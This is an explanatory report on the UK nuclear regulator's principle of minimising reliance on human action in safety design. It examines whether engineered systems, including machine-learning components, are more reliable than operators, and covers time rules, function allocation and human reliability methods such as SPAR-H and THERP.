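# Minimising reliance on human action in safety design, and the assumption that engineered systems are more reliable than people

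## The rule and the assumption behind it

Nuclear power stations, chemical works and other hazardous plants run processes that can kill people if they aren't stopped in time. When a nuclear reactor overheats, for example, it has to be shut down. An operator can notice the temperature and press a button, or equipment can sense the temperature and drop the control rods automatically. Safety engineers generally try to design plants so that safety depends as little as possible on what people do, because people get tired, misread instruments and make poor decisions under stress.

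The preference rests largely on the claim that equipment will do the job more reliably than a person would. Few engineers would dispute this for a temperature switch wired to a shutdown circuit. It is much less obvious for a machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from a written specification.

### What the UK regulator asks for

In the UK, the rule is principle EHF.2 in *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, last revised, lightly, in January 2020). The document is published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the independent body that licenses and inspects British nuclear sites. ONR's inspectors use the principles to judge whether a site's safety arguments are sound. EHF.2, one of twelve principles on human factors, states that designers should minimise "dependence on human action to maintain and recover a stable,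 safe state". For a reactor, this state means that the chain reaction has stopped sustaining itself, enough heat is leaving the fuel, and any continuing radioactive release is limited. Designers should also substantiate the "allocation of safety actions between humans and engineered structures, systems or components".

The principle requires designers to "minimise" reliance on human action and to "substantiate" their decision, whether they automate a task or leave it to a person. A designer who automates a task because the rule favours automation, but does not substantiate that choice, has met only the first requirement.

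Four terms from UK safety practice are needed to see what the proving involves.

ONR uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of a safety function, "a specific purpose that must be accomplished for safety". Shutting down the reactor is one example. It makes sense to compare an operator with a circuit because the function stays the same whichever one performs it.

A safety case is the set of documents in which the company running a site argues, with evidence, that the site is acceptably safe. Inspectors give no weight to a belief that equipment is dependable until the safety case states it and supports it with evidence.

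ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". UK law obliges the company to keep reducing risk until the cost or effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even where ONR would already call the risk broadly acceptable. ALARP also takes priority over the preference for automation, because ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors on protection that has to act quickly, makes every allocation between people and equipment subject to it. A designer can therefore minimise reliance on human action and still leave an action with an operator, if the cost of automating it would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

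The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective system does not work when the plant needs it. (ONR's glossary defines reliability as the probability that a system does work when called upon, so the one is simply 1 minus the other.) Multiplying it by how often the need arises gives the rate of unprotected faults:

unprotected faults per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

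If a fault that calls for shutdown happens once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, the plant will have that fault without protection once in 10,000 years on average. Analysts assign a similar number, the human error probability, to an operator's task, so in principle they can compare the operator's reliability with the equipment's.

A safety case has to rest on the reliability that the evidence supports, which may be a good deal worse than the true reliability. ONR's treatment of common-cause failure, where one shared cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards, is an example. ONR will not in general accept a claim that such failures happen less often than once in 100,000 demands. It describes this figure as a judgement about the best limit that current data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system, and allows for better claims if better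 data become available. A shutdown system might really fail only once in ten million demands, but its owner can't claim that because nobody has the evidence.

### What Adelard found in 2021

In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), the safety consultancy Adelard examined for the regulator how well the principles would apply to artificial intelligence and machine learning. It judged the principles strong but expected problems with the guidance beneath them, which would need interpretation and extra rationale before anyone could apply it to a machine-learning component.

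Adelard reached much the same conclusion about the human factors principles, with one exception. It called EHF.2 "potentially challenged" because, it said, the principle may contain "a hidden underlying assumption" that engineered systems and controls are more reliable and trustworthy than human actions. Adelard suggested that ONR might consider clarifying the principle, or its supporting guidance, to bring out a trade-off between minimising reliance on people and relying appropriately on machine learning.

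Adelard's comment on EHF.2 begins by saying that the principle still holds, provided that the machine-learning component can perform the task as dependably as safety requires. It then sets out three ways of arranging the work:

1. The component acts automatically and no human action is involved.
2. The component acts automatically and a person oversees it as a safety backup. Adelard thought this possibly against the principle. It might still be a way of gaining confidence in the component, unless incidents are so rare that the person's oversight yields no useful information.
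3. A person keeps the task, even though an automatic system with machine learning is available. Adelard classed this as against the principle.

Adelard gives two possible reasons for leaving the task with a person. One is that people judge the human to be more reliable or safer overall. The other is that the component "can't be demonstrated to be equivalent or better", in which case it may well be better, but no one can show that it is.

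Keeping the person for those reasons may not go against the principle as a whole. It does go against the "minimise" half of EHF.2. But a company that leaves shutdown to its operators because nobody can show how reliable the new component is has met the "substantiate" half, as long as it can also show that the operators are good enough. The two halves conflict whenever the more automated option has weaker evidence behind it. This was rarely a problem with conventional equipment, because the automatic option usually had good evidence too.

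Adelard's analysis also takes the component's reliability as given, whereas for EHF.2 establishing that reliability is the whole difficulty. A footnote in the review states the assumption that the component has sufficient integrity and performance for its task, and that its owners can demonstrate this, since "otherwise it would not be installed". Much of the later discussion, about operators who trust the component too much or too little, or lose their skills, concerns a plant where this assumption holds.

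The principle gets harder to apply the further people are removed from the task. Adelard found it unclear exactly how to use EHF.2 where machine learning has replaced the operators altogether. It also asked at what point a task that people once did stops counting as a replaced human task and becomes an ordinary part of the engineering. This matters in practice because once everyone has forgotten that a person used to do the job, nobody is likely to ask whether the person did it better.

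### Where ONR states the assumption openly

It is fair to call the assumption "hidden" in EHF.2, which contains nothing about whether people or machines are more reliable, but less fair to say this of ONR's documents as a whole. In its 2024 guide on early initiation, ONR writes that automatic initiation of a safety system is "normally regarded as being a more reliable means" of getting the right equipment to work than operator action, especially where protection has to come early. ONR also expects in this guide that a plant should need no human intervention for about thirty minutes after its safety systems start. The principles themselves also link automation to reliability in ERL.3, which calls for automatic engineered measures wherever protective action must be "reliable and rapid".

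ONR gives little support for its statement that automatic initiation is normally regarded as more reliable. It does not say who holds this view or on what data. At that point the guide cites principle EKP.5, which ranks safety measures in order of preference, with passive features at the top and automatic equipment above anything an operator has to start. EKP.5 gives no failure rates for any of these measures.

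The claim may still be right, and ONR gives a sensible argument for it elsewhere in the guide: operators are most likely to err just after a fault begins, when alarms are sounding and they don't yet understand what has happened. But that argument is about how people perform at a particular moment, and it doesn't establish how reliable any given piece of equipment is.

The ranking also means that a company that wants to keep a person in the role has to justify that choice. In its guidance on procedures and administrative controls, ONR expects a safety case that relies on such controls to give a robust justification for not using measures from higher up the order. This could tilt the decision towards machine learning before anyone has looked at the evidence, but ERL.1, the principle on reliability claims, limits this effect. Under ERL.1, a company should allow for a system's novelty, how much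 relevant experience exists, and uncertainty about the conditions the system will face. The text beneath the principle also asks for suitable analysis and data. A company that cannot meet these demands for a new component has a straightforward reason not to use it.

### Three readings of the assumption

People who say that engineered systems are more reliable than human action can mean quite different things:

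- Engineered systems are always more reliable than people at delivering safety functions.
- Engineered systems are usually more reliable than people at delivering them.
- The evidence shows that this engineered system, doing this job under these conditions, is more reliable than the people who would otherwise do it.

ONR doesn't hold that equipment is always better. The word "normally" in its own guide concedes exceptions, and the principles ask designers to weigh the "differing capabilities and limitations" of people and equipment. They also tell designers to consider the possible need for someone to take manual control when an automatic system fails. (That last instruction is compatible with the equipment being the more reliable of the two, since a less reliable backup can still be worth having.)

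The claim that engineered systems are usually more reliable than people is about a population of systems. If most automatic shutdown systems have outperformed most operators, a regulator can reasonably start from automation and ask for reasons to depart from it. But the average doesn't establish how good any one system is. Adelard argues similarly that a recommendation in a technical standard can be good policy across many systems, while what each system has achieved still has to be demonstrated. Adelard's example is diversity in software development, which can be shown to increase reliability on average, although whether and how much it has helped a given system needs separate evaluation.

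Whether engineered systems are "usually" more reliable than people also depends on which systems are counted. ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), the regulator's guide to applying EHF.2, explains that dividing work between people and machines used to be straightforward because automation could do only simple things. Engineers gave machines the tasks that machines did better and left the rest to people. A generalisation based on simple automation may not hold for a component that recognises objects in a video feed or diagnoses a fault from dozens of sensors.

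The "substantiate" half of EHF.2 calls for evidence about the particular system, which is close to the last reading in the list but not identical to it. When a task is given to an operator, ONR wants the company to demonstrate that the action is feasible and "sufficiently reliable". That means meeting a requirement, not outperforming an engineered alternative. A comparison is needed when a designer takes a task away from people and gives superior reliability as the reason, and it must then be supported like any other claim in the safety case. Adelard took a similar view of new monitoring systems, judging that they would have to be demonstrated to be at least as good as the existing human tasks, and probably better, to justify the change.

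A component can be more reliable than people without having been shown to be. Suppose, as an invented example, that operators fail to carry out a certain shutdown once in every 100 demands, and that either of two machine-learning components could replace them. One would actually fail once in 1,000 demands, ten times better than the operators, and the other once in 20, five times worse. Each has passed ten realistic tests without a failure. The good component had about a 99% chance of doing that and the bad one about a 60% chance (0.95 to the power of ten), so the results do very little to distinguish them. A designer who assumes that engineered systems are usually more reliable than people might install either, while one who has to substantiate the choice can't yet install either on the ground that it beats the operators. The second designer will have to turn down the good component along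 with the bad until there is more evidence, and people who want faster adoption of machine learning are right to point out this drawback.

### ONR's guidance since the review

ONR has changed some of the guidance around EHF.2 but kept the principle's wording. Its quotations of it in May 2023 and November 2024 match the January 2020 text of the principles.

The larger change came in the 2023 guide on allocation of function. ONR restructured it around a process consistent with BS EN 61839:2014, a British and European standard for nuclear control rooms, and extended its guiding principles on the use of automation. ONR's summary of the revisions does not mention Adelard's review, but the guide moves in the direction Adelard wanted. In it, ONR warns inspectors that simple lists of what people do better and what machines do better are probably no longer good practice, because technology can now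 do tasks that people used to do, and because people and equipment often perform a function together. ONR also asks companies to explicitly consider and substantiate each allocation decision, in proportion to what is at stake, which leaves designers much less room to rely on "usually".

ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), the new edition of a guide that Adelard had reviewed, expands the regulator's discussion of automated and autonomous assistive systems and moves it to a separate appendix. ONR also describes the level of automation, and the reliability it requires, as a separate issue from the design of displays and controls, and says human factors inspectors should consider it jointly with their control and instrumentation colleagues. This is sensible, because an inspector who understands operator error may not be able to judge how a neural network fails.

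The guide that ONR reissued in November 2024 includes the sentence saying that automatic initiation is "normally regarded" as more reliable. ONR reissued the guide after what it described as a fit-for-purpose review, in which it applied a new template and checked that the references were still valid.

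## How designers decide what is left to people

A designer who follows ONR's principles first asks whether a safety job needs to exist at all, rather than whether a person or a machine should do it. If the job is needed, the designer works down a list of ways to get it done without relying on people. Operators get the jobs that remain, and ONR also limits how soon after a fault a safety case may rely on them.

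### The order of preference

The starting point is principle EKP.1, which calls for an "inherently safe" design. ONR uses this term for a design that avoids a radiological hazard instead of controlling it. For example, a tank's dimensions can make it impossible for the nuclear material inside to start a chain reaction, so neither people nor equipment have to prevent one.

Most hazards remain after this step, because a reactor can't generate power without fuel that produces heat and radiation. Under EKP.2 the designer then tries to make the plant tolerant of faults, so that a failure either moves it towards a safer condition or makes things worse only slowly. Many existing reactors behave like this. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of research on dividing work between people and machines, explains that the nuclear reaction in a large water-cooled reactor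 slows as the reactor gets hotter. This gives operators time to deal with the cause.

For the hazards that are left, ONR lists five kinds of safety measure under EKP.5 and wants designers to stay as near the top of the list as they can:

1. Passive measures, which need no control system, no active equipment and no person. Cooling water that circulates because hot water rises is an example.
2. Active equipment that starts automatically.
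3. Active equipment that somebody has to start by hand after a fault.
4. Administrative measures, such as procedures that staff must follow.
5. Measures that limit the consequences, such as filters that catch radioactive material.

The ranking reflects when a measure acts as well as whether it relies on people. A filter may need nobody to operate it, but it comes last because it only helps once something has already gone wrong. ONR notes that designers who choose a measure near the top can still add others from lower down. It wants plants to have several independent barriers, so that if one fails another can compensate.

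Most plants therefore use several kinds of measure at once. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* describes what happens when a tube bursts in a steam generator, where water from the reactor heats other water to make steam. The reactor will probably shut down automatically, and if it doesn't, the operator shuts it down. The operator then follows a procedure to close off the damaged generator and redirect the feedwater to the others. Meanwhile, natural circulation keeps water moving over the fuel without anyone having to control it.

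A designer can use passive equipment to remove every action operators would have to take after a fault, but mistakes made months earlier can still defeat the protection in many ways. According to the same review, natural circulation may not cool the fuel properly if somebody left a valve closed after maintenance or refitted a component incorrectly. ONR covers such mistakes under a separate principle, EHF.3, which applies to maintenance and testing staff as well as engineers and managers who never touch the plant.

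### Thirty minutes without operators

ONR prefers automatic equipment to manual equipment more strongly when a fault develops quickly. Under principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically and need no human help when responding to fast-acting faults, which ONR typically defines as those that need a response in less than thirty minutes. If a safety system does need people later on, the company should show under ESS.9 that the system can run unaided for long enough, which is about thirty minutes according to the text beneath that principle.

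The thirty-minute figure is a convention, and little changes at exactly that point. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a study of operators, and points out that any estimate of how long people need would depend on the event, the plant and the support operators have. The rule is meant to make designers install big enough equipment, such as a tank with enough cooling water to last until the crew has had time to think.

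European regulators agree that equipment should control a fault for thirty minutes without operator action, but they start the count at different points. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which publishes common safety levels for existing reactors, counts from the event that starts the fault. ONR counts from when the plant indicates to the operators that a safety system needs to act. Suppose a pipe starts leaking at 3.00 and the alarm sounds at 3.10. WENRA's thirty minutes end at 3.30 and ONR's at 3.40, so under ONR's rule the equipment must cope alone for ten minutes longer. In many events the alarm sounds almost immediately, so there is little difference. WENRA allows earlier operator actions if the company justifies them and has clear procedures that crews regularly practise in a full-scale simulator.

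In its guidance on safety analysis, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests that the minimum might be 30 minutes for an action in the control room and 60 minutes for one out in the plant. ONR has no 60-minute rule in its principles and warns that an hour may not be enough. When the control room sends somebody to a valve, ONR wants the analysis to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosing the problem, plus the time needed to pass on the instruction, get there and do the work. If the steps after diagnosis take 40 minutes, the analysis should allow at least 70 minutes in total.

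Thirty minutes can also be far too long. ONR gives the example of a crane driver who is already in control of the load, gets a clear alarm and always responds by stopping. A company can argue for a shorter time here because the driver has almost nothing to diagnose. Operators of simple facilities can argue similarly for the whole site. The owner of an existing plant that doesn't meet the rule can keep an early operator action by showing that automating the protection isn't reasonably practicable.

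The rule applies only to design basis analysis, the deliberately pessimistic study of the faults that a plant must be able to withstand. For probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely different sequences of failures are, ONR wants best estimates, so an analyst can count an action as done at ten minutes if the evidence suggests that people would have finished it by then.

ONR also doesn't apply the rule to severe accidents, which go beyond the faults that designers planned for. By that stage the automatic protection may already have failed, so the response may have to rely on people. Severe accidents are also the events that operators are least prepared for. Their only experience comes from emergency exercises and perhaps some sessions in simulators with limited models, so ONR tells inspectors to treat claims about early action with considerable caution.

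### Comparing the time available with the time required

To find out whether operators can do a job in time, engineers first model the fault to see how soon the job must be done. Human factors specialists then use task analysis, simulation or observation to estimate how long a crew needs to detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and act.

In an example with invented figures, a fault leaves a reactor needing a second supply of cooling water, which operators start by hand. The crew takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 10 to diagnose the fault, 6 to plan what to do and another 8 to start the supply.

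| Event | Minutes after the need arises |
| --- | --- |
| Alarm sounds | 2 |
| Crew is ready to act | 20 |
| Safety case may start counting on the crew | 32 |
| Crew finishes, by the safety case's reckoning | 40 |
| Latest time at which the second supply must start | 55 |

The crew is ready at minute 20, but in the safety case designers can't count on any action before minute 32, which is thirty minutes after the alarm. They therefore have to assume the crew finishes at minute 40. This is 15 minutes before the deadline, so the timing is acceptable.

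If the first supply were smaller and the deadline fell at minute 35, the crew would probably still meet it, since they could be ready at minute 20 and finish at minute 28. The designer couldn't claim this in the safety case, though, because under the rule the action counts as finished only at minute 40. The designer would have to enlarge the first supply, automate the changeover or justify an exception. In the probabilistic analysis of the same plant, an analyst could count the action as finished at minute 28, or earlier if the 20-minute estimate was pessimistic.

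The rule makes no difference if the crew is slow. If diagnosis takes 30 minutes instead of 10, the crew is ready at minute 40 and finishes at minute 48, and the safety case has to use those times. That leaves only 7 minutes before the original deadline of minute 55.

A crew with enough time to act may still get it wrong. ONR reminds inspectors that time is never the only influence on operators and may not be the main one, since alarms, procedures and training also matter. Analysts combine these influences in a human error probability.

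In its 2021 review for ONR, Adelard asked whether the thirty-minute assumption would still be reasonable for a system with machine learning. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A component that suggests the right diagnosis could save the crew time, but a wrong suggestion could delay them by more than thirty minutes, because they would have to realise it was wrong before they could start on the real problem.

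### Starting a safety system and stopping one

ONR holds that operators should be able to start an automatic safety system themselves, but should not be able to cancel a correct action once the system has begun it.

It makes sense to let operators act first when they see trouble coming before instrument readings reach the level that triggers the system. They may also need to step in when the system fails to start or doesn't work properly, and ONR says nothing should prevent this, even in the first thirty minutes. An unnecessary shutdown usually means some lost production, but cancelling a necessary one removes protection when the plant needs it, at the stage when operators are most likely to have misunderstood the situation. ONR therefore wants operators to be unable to switch off or turn down a working system during the first thirty minutes while a protection signal still requires it.

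The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, is the classic case for this restriction. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it. After about two minutes, the pressure had dropped so far that emergency pumps automatically started forcing water in. Less than five minutes into the accident, the operators shut down one of these pumps and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

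They did this because a gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, and their training had taught them not to let it fill up. But the reactor was losing water. More than two hours passed before somebody closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted. The Kemeny Commission (1979), which investigated the accident for the US president, concluded in *The Need for Change* that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the staff had left the emergency cooling running early on.

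On a plant that met ONR's expectation, the operators could not have turned the pumps down while pressure was still low enough to require them. So the accident is strong evidence for stopping people from cancelling automatic protection in the first few minutes.

The accident is much weaker evidence that equipment is more reliable than people. Equipment failures started it, including the relief valve that stuck open, and a person eventually stopped the leak. A light on the control panel also misled the operators. They took it to mean that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. ONR warns against indirect measurements of this kind in its principles. For example, a designer who needs to know whether coolant is flowing should measure the flow instead of inferring it from the power going to a pump or valve.

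The restriction also depends on knowing what a "correct" action is. ONR says a system acts correctly if it responds as it should to a current demand. This is fairly easy to establish when the demand comes from a majority of pressure gauges passing a set value, which guards against one faulty gauge. If a machine-learning component decides whether there is a demand, engineers may have no set value to check its decision against. A lock that prevents operators from cancelling its correct decisions would then also prevent them from cancelling its mistakes.

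### Dividing the work

The hierarchy tells designers which kind of measure to prefer, but they still have to decide who does each task. For a long time the standard aid was a list that appeared in a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It compared people with the machines of the day:

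| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
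| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Dropping the control rods when the temperature passes a limit clearly belongs in the list's machine column, while working out why the temperature rose belonged in the human column, at least in 1951. Machines have since taken on some of the tasks in the human column, which is partly why ONR now discourages such lists. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* notes that machines sometimes do these tasks as well as people or better. The list doesn't show how often a person or a machine gets any of the tasks wrong.

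The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out a more systematic process in NUREG-0711, its guide for reviewing how a company that wants to build a plant has dealt with human factors. The company first works out which functions the plant needs to stay safe, what conditions call for each one and how to tell that it is working. It then allocates the functions. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) reports that American guidance defines this step as assigning responsibility for functions to personnel, automation or a combination of the two. The company has to give its technical reasons for each decision and include the work that automation creates for people, such as monitoring an automatic system and taking over if it fails. Idaho National Laboratory's survey of guidance on the subject (2024) lists the NRC's documents alongside IEC 61839, the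 international version of the standard behind ONR's guide.

According to *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from the same laboratory, any such process depends on two questions: is complete automation mandatory, for instance for safety reasons, and is it achievable? If the answer to either is no, the designer has to divide the work between people and machines. For a safety case, complete automation is achievable only if the company can also demonstrate that it is reliable enough.

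In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to dividing up tasks between people and machines at all. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that lists like Fitts's treat people and machines as interchangeable parts, as if a designer could give a person's task to a machine without changing anything else. In practice, automating a task changes the work that remains. An operator who used to watch a temperature and press a button now has to know whether the automatic shutdown has worked, why it acted and what to do if it fails, possibly without the skills that regular practice used to maintain. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to spend less effort on deciding who does what and more on how people and automation will work together.

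Their objection undermines the simplest justification for automating the shutdown, though it doesn't show that automating it was a mistake. That justification compares how often the operator failed at the old task with how often the machine fails at it, and leaves out the errors people make in the new tasks.

The NRC's guidance is now under review for much the same reasons. The current version of NUREG-0711 dates from 2012, but *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* traces the main technical basis for the guidance on allocation to a 1983 report. The paper reviews 123 sources published since then, 111 of which discuss how to keep people "in the loop", meaning aware of what the automation is doing and able to step in. Most of the sources recommend a moderate level of automation, where the machine acts after a person approves or gives the person a chance to intervene. Nearly all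 of the 111 recommend leaving the decisions to people.

This is hard to reconcile with EHF.2 and the hierarchy, under which designers should rely on people as little as possible. One reason is that researchers and regulators are trying to solve different problems. Most of the research, which spans fields including aviation and robotics, is about keeping operators alert and skilled across all their work, while ONR's rule is about the few actions that keep a plant safe after a fault. A designer can follow both by automating the shutdown and leaving much of the plant's routine operation to people. The recommendations also summarise what the literature advises, and don't establish that moderately automated plants have fewer accidents.

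In a draft rule for advanced reactors issued in October 2024, the NRC also proposed that applicants show how they divide safety functions not only between people and automation but also among active equipment, passive equipment and the inherent characteristics of the design. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* cites a suggestion by Green and colleagues that reviewers of a design that supposedly needs no human action should also examine how well it withstands human mistakes. This would help to catch errors such as a valve left closed.

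Designers have the least guidance on adaptive automation, which moves tasks between people and machines while the plant is running, for example when an operator becomes overloaded. In a research letter, the NRC found relatively few guidelines for allocating functions in such systems. The designer has to decide what should trigger each transfer, and every transfer changes which human actions the safety case depends on.

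### The same preference in other industries

Engineers outside the nuclear industry work to similar rules. Refineries and chemical plants use IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic protection systems. Its introduction recommends an inherently safe process, usually the best way to achieve safety in its view, and protective systems for the risk that remains. Like ONR, it makes starting protection easier than stopping it. Once the system has put the process into a safe state, it must normally stay there until somebody deliberately resets the system, and operators normally have a separate way to trigger the protection, such as an emergency stop button. However, IEC 61511 doesn't rank equipment above people as plainly as ONR does, and companies can count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection.

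ISO 12100 sets out three steps for designing safe machinery. Designers first make the machine itself safe, then add guards and other protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions to users. The standard explains this order by saying that safety built into the machine is likely to last, whereas guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. This argument is about reliability, but it doesn't simply favour equipment over people, since it treats guards as fallible too.

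The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, ranks engineered safety devices above warning devices, and warning devices above procedures and training. But for any given severity of accident, it also requires developers to analyse and test software more thoroughly the more freely the software can act without a person able to intervene. A designer who removes the person therefore moves up the ranking but has to produce better evidence that the software is safe.

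### Reasons that don't depend on greater reliability

Engineers give several reasons for preferring automatic protection, often together. Most of these reasons can hold even if the equipment is no more reliable overall than the people it replaces.

Speed is the clearest example. If a reactor has to shut down within two seconds, even an operator who never makes a mistake will be too late, and a mediocre automatic system will do better. The designer has to show that the equipment is fast and dependable enough, but doesn't need to compare it with people, who can't do the job at all. Speed isn't a reason to automate a task that can wait an hour.

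Equipment also doesn't suffer from stress. A simple shutdown circuit works as well in the first minute of a fault as at any other time, while operators perform worse in that minute. A machine that makes more mistakes than people on average could therefore still be the better choice for the first few minutes. When it works, it also leaves the crew free to think. Adelard, in the review for ONR, expected that automation could reduce workload and so stress and fatigue, but warned that operators who feel less in control of a machine-learning system might become more stressed.

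Equipment is also often easier to test. Engineers can try a shutdown circuit hundreds of times, and unless it wears out or somebody alters it, it will behave the same way next month. They can test operators in a simulator, but the operators know it is a simulator, and the next shift has different people. If a circuit and a crew would each fail once in 1,000 demands, the circuit's owner may be able to demonstrate this, but the crew's employer probably can't. That is a good reason to choose the circuit even though it is no more reliable.

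Testing gets harder as equipment becomes more complicated. ONR accepts that computer-based safety systems are usually too complex for traditional methods of assessing reliability. It asks instead for evidence of how well the developers built the software and for independent checks, and it highly recommends statistical testing. A machine-learning component, unlike a simple circuit, may be little or no easier to test than a person.

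Automation can also keep people out of danger. Starting a pump by hand may mean sending someone into a room full of steam or radiation, and ONR wants inspectors to consider the conditions a fault creates where someone has to act. Starting the pump automatically could therefore be worthwhile even if it were slightly less reliable than having a person do it, as long as the added risk to everyone else was small.

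With a temperature switch, these reasons and reliability usually favour the same choice, so designers have rarely needed to separate them. A machine-learning component might be fast, unaffected by stress and able to keep people away from the hazard, yet hard to test and no more reliable than the operators. A company could still argue for it on the grounds of speed or distance from the hazard. But if the company argues that the component will fail less often than people would, it needs an estimate of how often each fails.

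## How human failure is estimated

To estimate how often people will fail at a task, safety analysts use human reliability analysis, a family of methods that grew up mainly in the nuclear industry. The result is a human error probability. In the Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012), a guide for the energy industry, the definition is a simple fraction:

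human error probability = errors made ÷ opportunities to make them

If crews start a pump by hand 1,000 times and get it wrong five times, the estimated probability of error is 0.005. But such records are rare for the actions that matter most, because a crew can go a whole career without meeting the fault that calls for them. Early attempts to build large databases of human error also stalled, perhaps because companies didn't want to publish their staff's mistakes. Instead, analysts usually take a general figure for similar tasks and adjust it for the conditions.

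### From a job to a number

The analyst first identifies the human actions that matter to safety. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors, divides these into three groups: work before a fault that can leave equipment unavailable, such as valve maintenance; actions that can start a fault; and responses to a fault.

Next the analyst breaks each job into steps, preferably after watching people do it, because an analyst who only reads the procedure may estimate the reliability of a step that nobody carries out. The Energy Institute describes a job in which operators drained water from the bottom of a hydrocarbon storage tank. The procedure required them to take a sample to find out where the water ended and the hydrocarbon began. None of them did, because they could see, hear and smell the difference, and the equipment made sampling hard.

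For each step, the analyst lists the possible errors, such as doing it too late, in the wrong order or not at all. The analyst then gives each error a base probability, adjusts it for the conditions, allows for the chance that somebody will catch the mistake, and combines the results.

### A worked example

SPAR-H is a simplified method that the NRC uses to analyse events at American nuclear plants. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, explain how it works. (Gertman helped to develop it.)

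Take the crew from the earlier example, who had to diagnose a fault and start a second supply of cooling water by hand. SPAR-H gives a base probability of 0.01 for getting a diagnosis wrong and 0.001 for getting an action wrong. The analyst then rates eight conditions: the time available, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the quality of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how the work is organised. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 if the condition is normal. For a highly complex diagnosis the multiplier is 5. If everything else is normal, the calculation is:

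- diagnosis: 0.01 × 5 = 0.05
- action: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- total: 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051

The crew would fail about once in 20 attempts, nearly always because it misunderstood the problem. A better start button would therefore help very little, but a display that made the fault easier to recognise could help a lot.

The rating for time has a particularly large effect. The table shows how the estimate changes if the analyst changes only the time available for the diagnosis.

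| Time for diagnosis | Multiplier | Probability that the crew fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barely adequate | 10 | 0.501 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.051 |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0015 |

If there isn't enough time, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1. If three or more conditions are worse than normal, the analyst uses a correction formula, because multiplication could give a probability above 1.

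The analyst also has to consider whether somebody will notice the mistake in time. Suppose a colleague reviews the diagnosis and the response, and would fail as often as the crew if working alone. If their failures were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.051 × 0.051, or about 0.0026. But the colleague may be looking at the same misleading display, or may trust the crew too much to check properly. SPAR-H has formulas for this dependence. When it is moderate, the probability that the colleague fails, given that the crew has failed, is (1 + 6 × 0.051) ÷ 7, or about 0.19.

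| Dependence between crew and colleague | Probability that the colleague also fails | Probability that both fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.051 | 0.0026 |
| Low | 0.098 | 0.0050 |
| Moderate | 0.19 | 0.0095 |
| High | 0.53 | 0.027 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.051 |

Under SPAR-H, the analyst assumes complete dependence if the colleague belongs to the same crew and checks the work in the same place at about the same time, and so gives the check no credit. If the colleague is from a different crew, the dependence is moderate and the combined probability is 0.0095. For a fault that happens once in ten years, the plant would then be without its second supply about once in 1,000 years.

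The Energy Institute gives an example of how colleagues' checks of each other's work can fail. The procedure at a chemical plant required two operators to check that they had the right chemical. The company wanted two independent checks, but the operators thought they should work as a team, so one looked at the chemical while the other filled in the form, and both signed.

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the reasons for the multipliers' values are harder to find. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the main documents on SPAR-H do not clearly explain them. Most of the multipliers go back to an older method called THERP.

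### THERP and IDHEAS

Alan Swain and Henry Guttman of Sandia National Laboratories published THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, for the NRC in 1983. They drew on data from reactor control rooms, weapons manufacturing and chemical processing, and on experts' estimates. According to Boring and Gertman, THERP is the most widely used method of human reliability analysis. SPAR-H's probabilities come from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right.

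THERP requires much more detail than SPAR-H. The analyst breaks a job into individual operations and draws a tree that splits into success and failure at each one. The analyst then uses THERP's 27 tables to find a probability for each operation and adjustments for stress, experience and the type of task. To get the overall probability of failure, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure and adds the results.

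In an Energy Institute example, a tube bursts in a propane condenser. An operator has to close the two propane valves before the two water valves, because closing the water valves first could rupture the condenser. After adjusting for stress, the analyst estimates a 0.05 chance that the operator closes them in the wrong order. The other failures, in which a valve sticks open and the operator doesn't notice or can't close it, add only about 0.0005. A tube bursts about once every three years, so the operator would get the order wrong about once in 60 years.

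The estimate depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the job. The Energy Institute shows that an analyst could instead treat the same job as a single stressful task with a chance of recovery and, again using THERP's values, get a failure probability of 0.0063, about an eighth of the first estimate. The quicker analysis gives the lower figure because it identifies fewer ways to fail.

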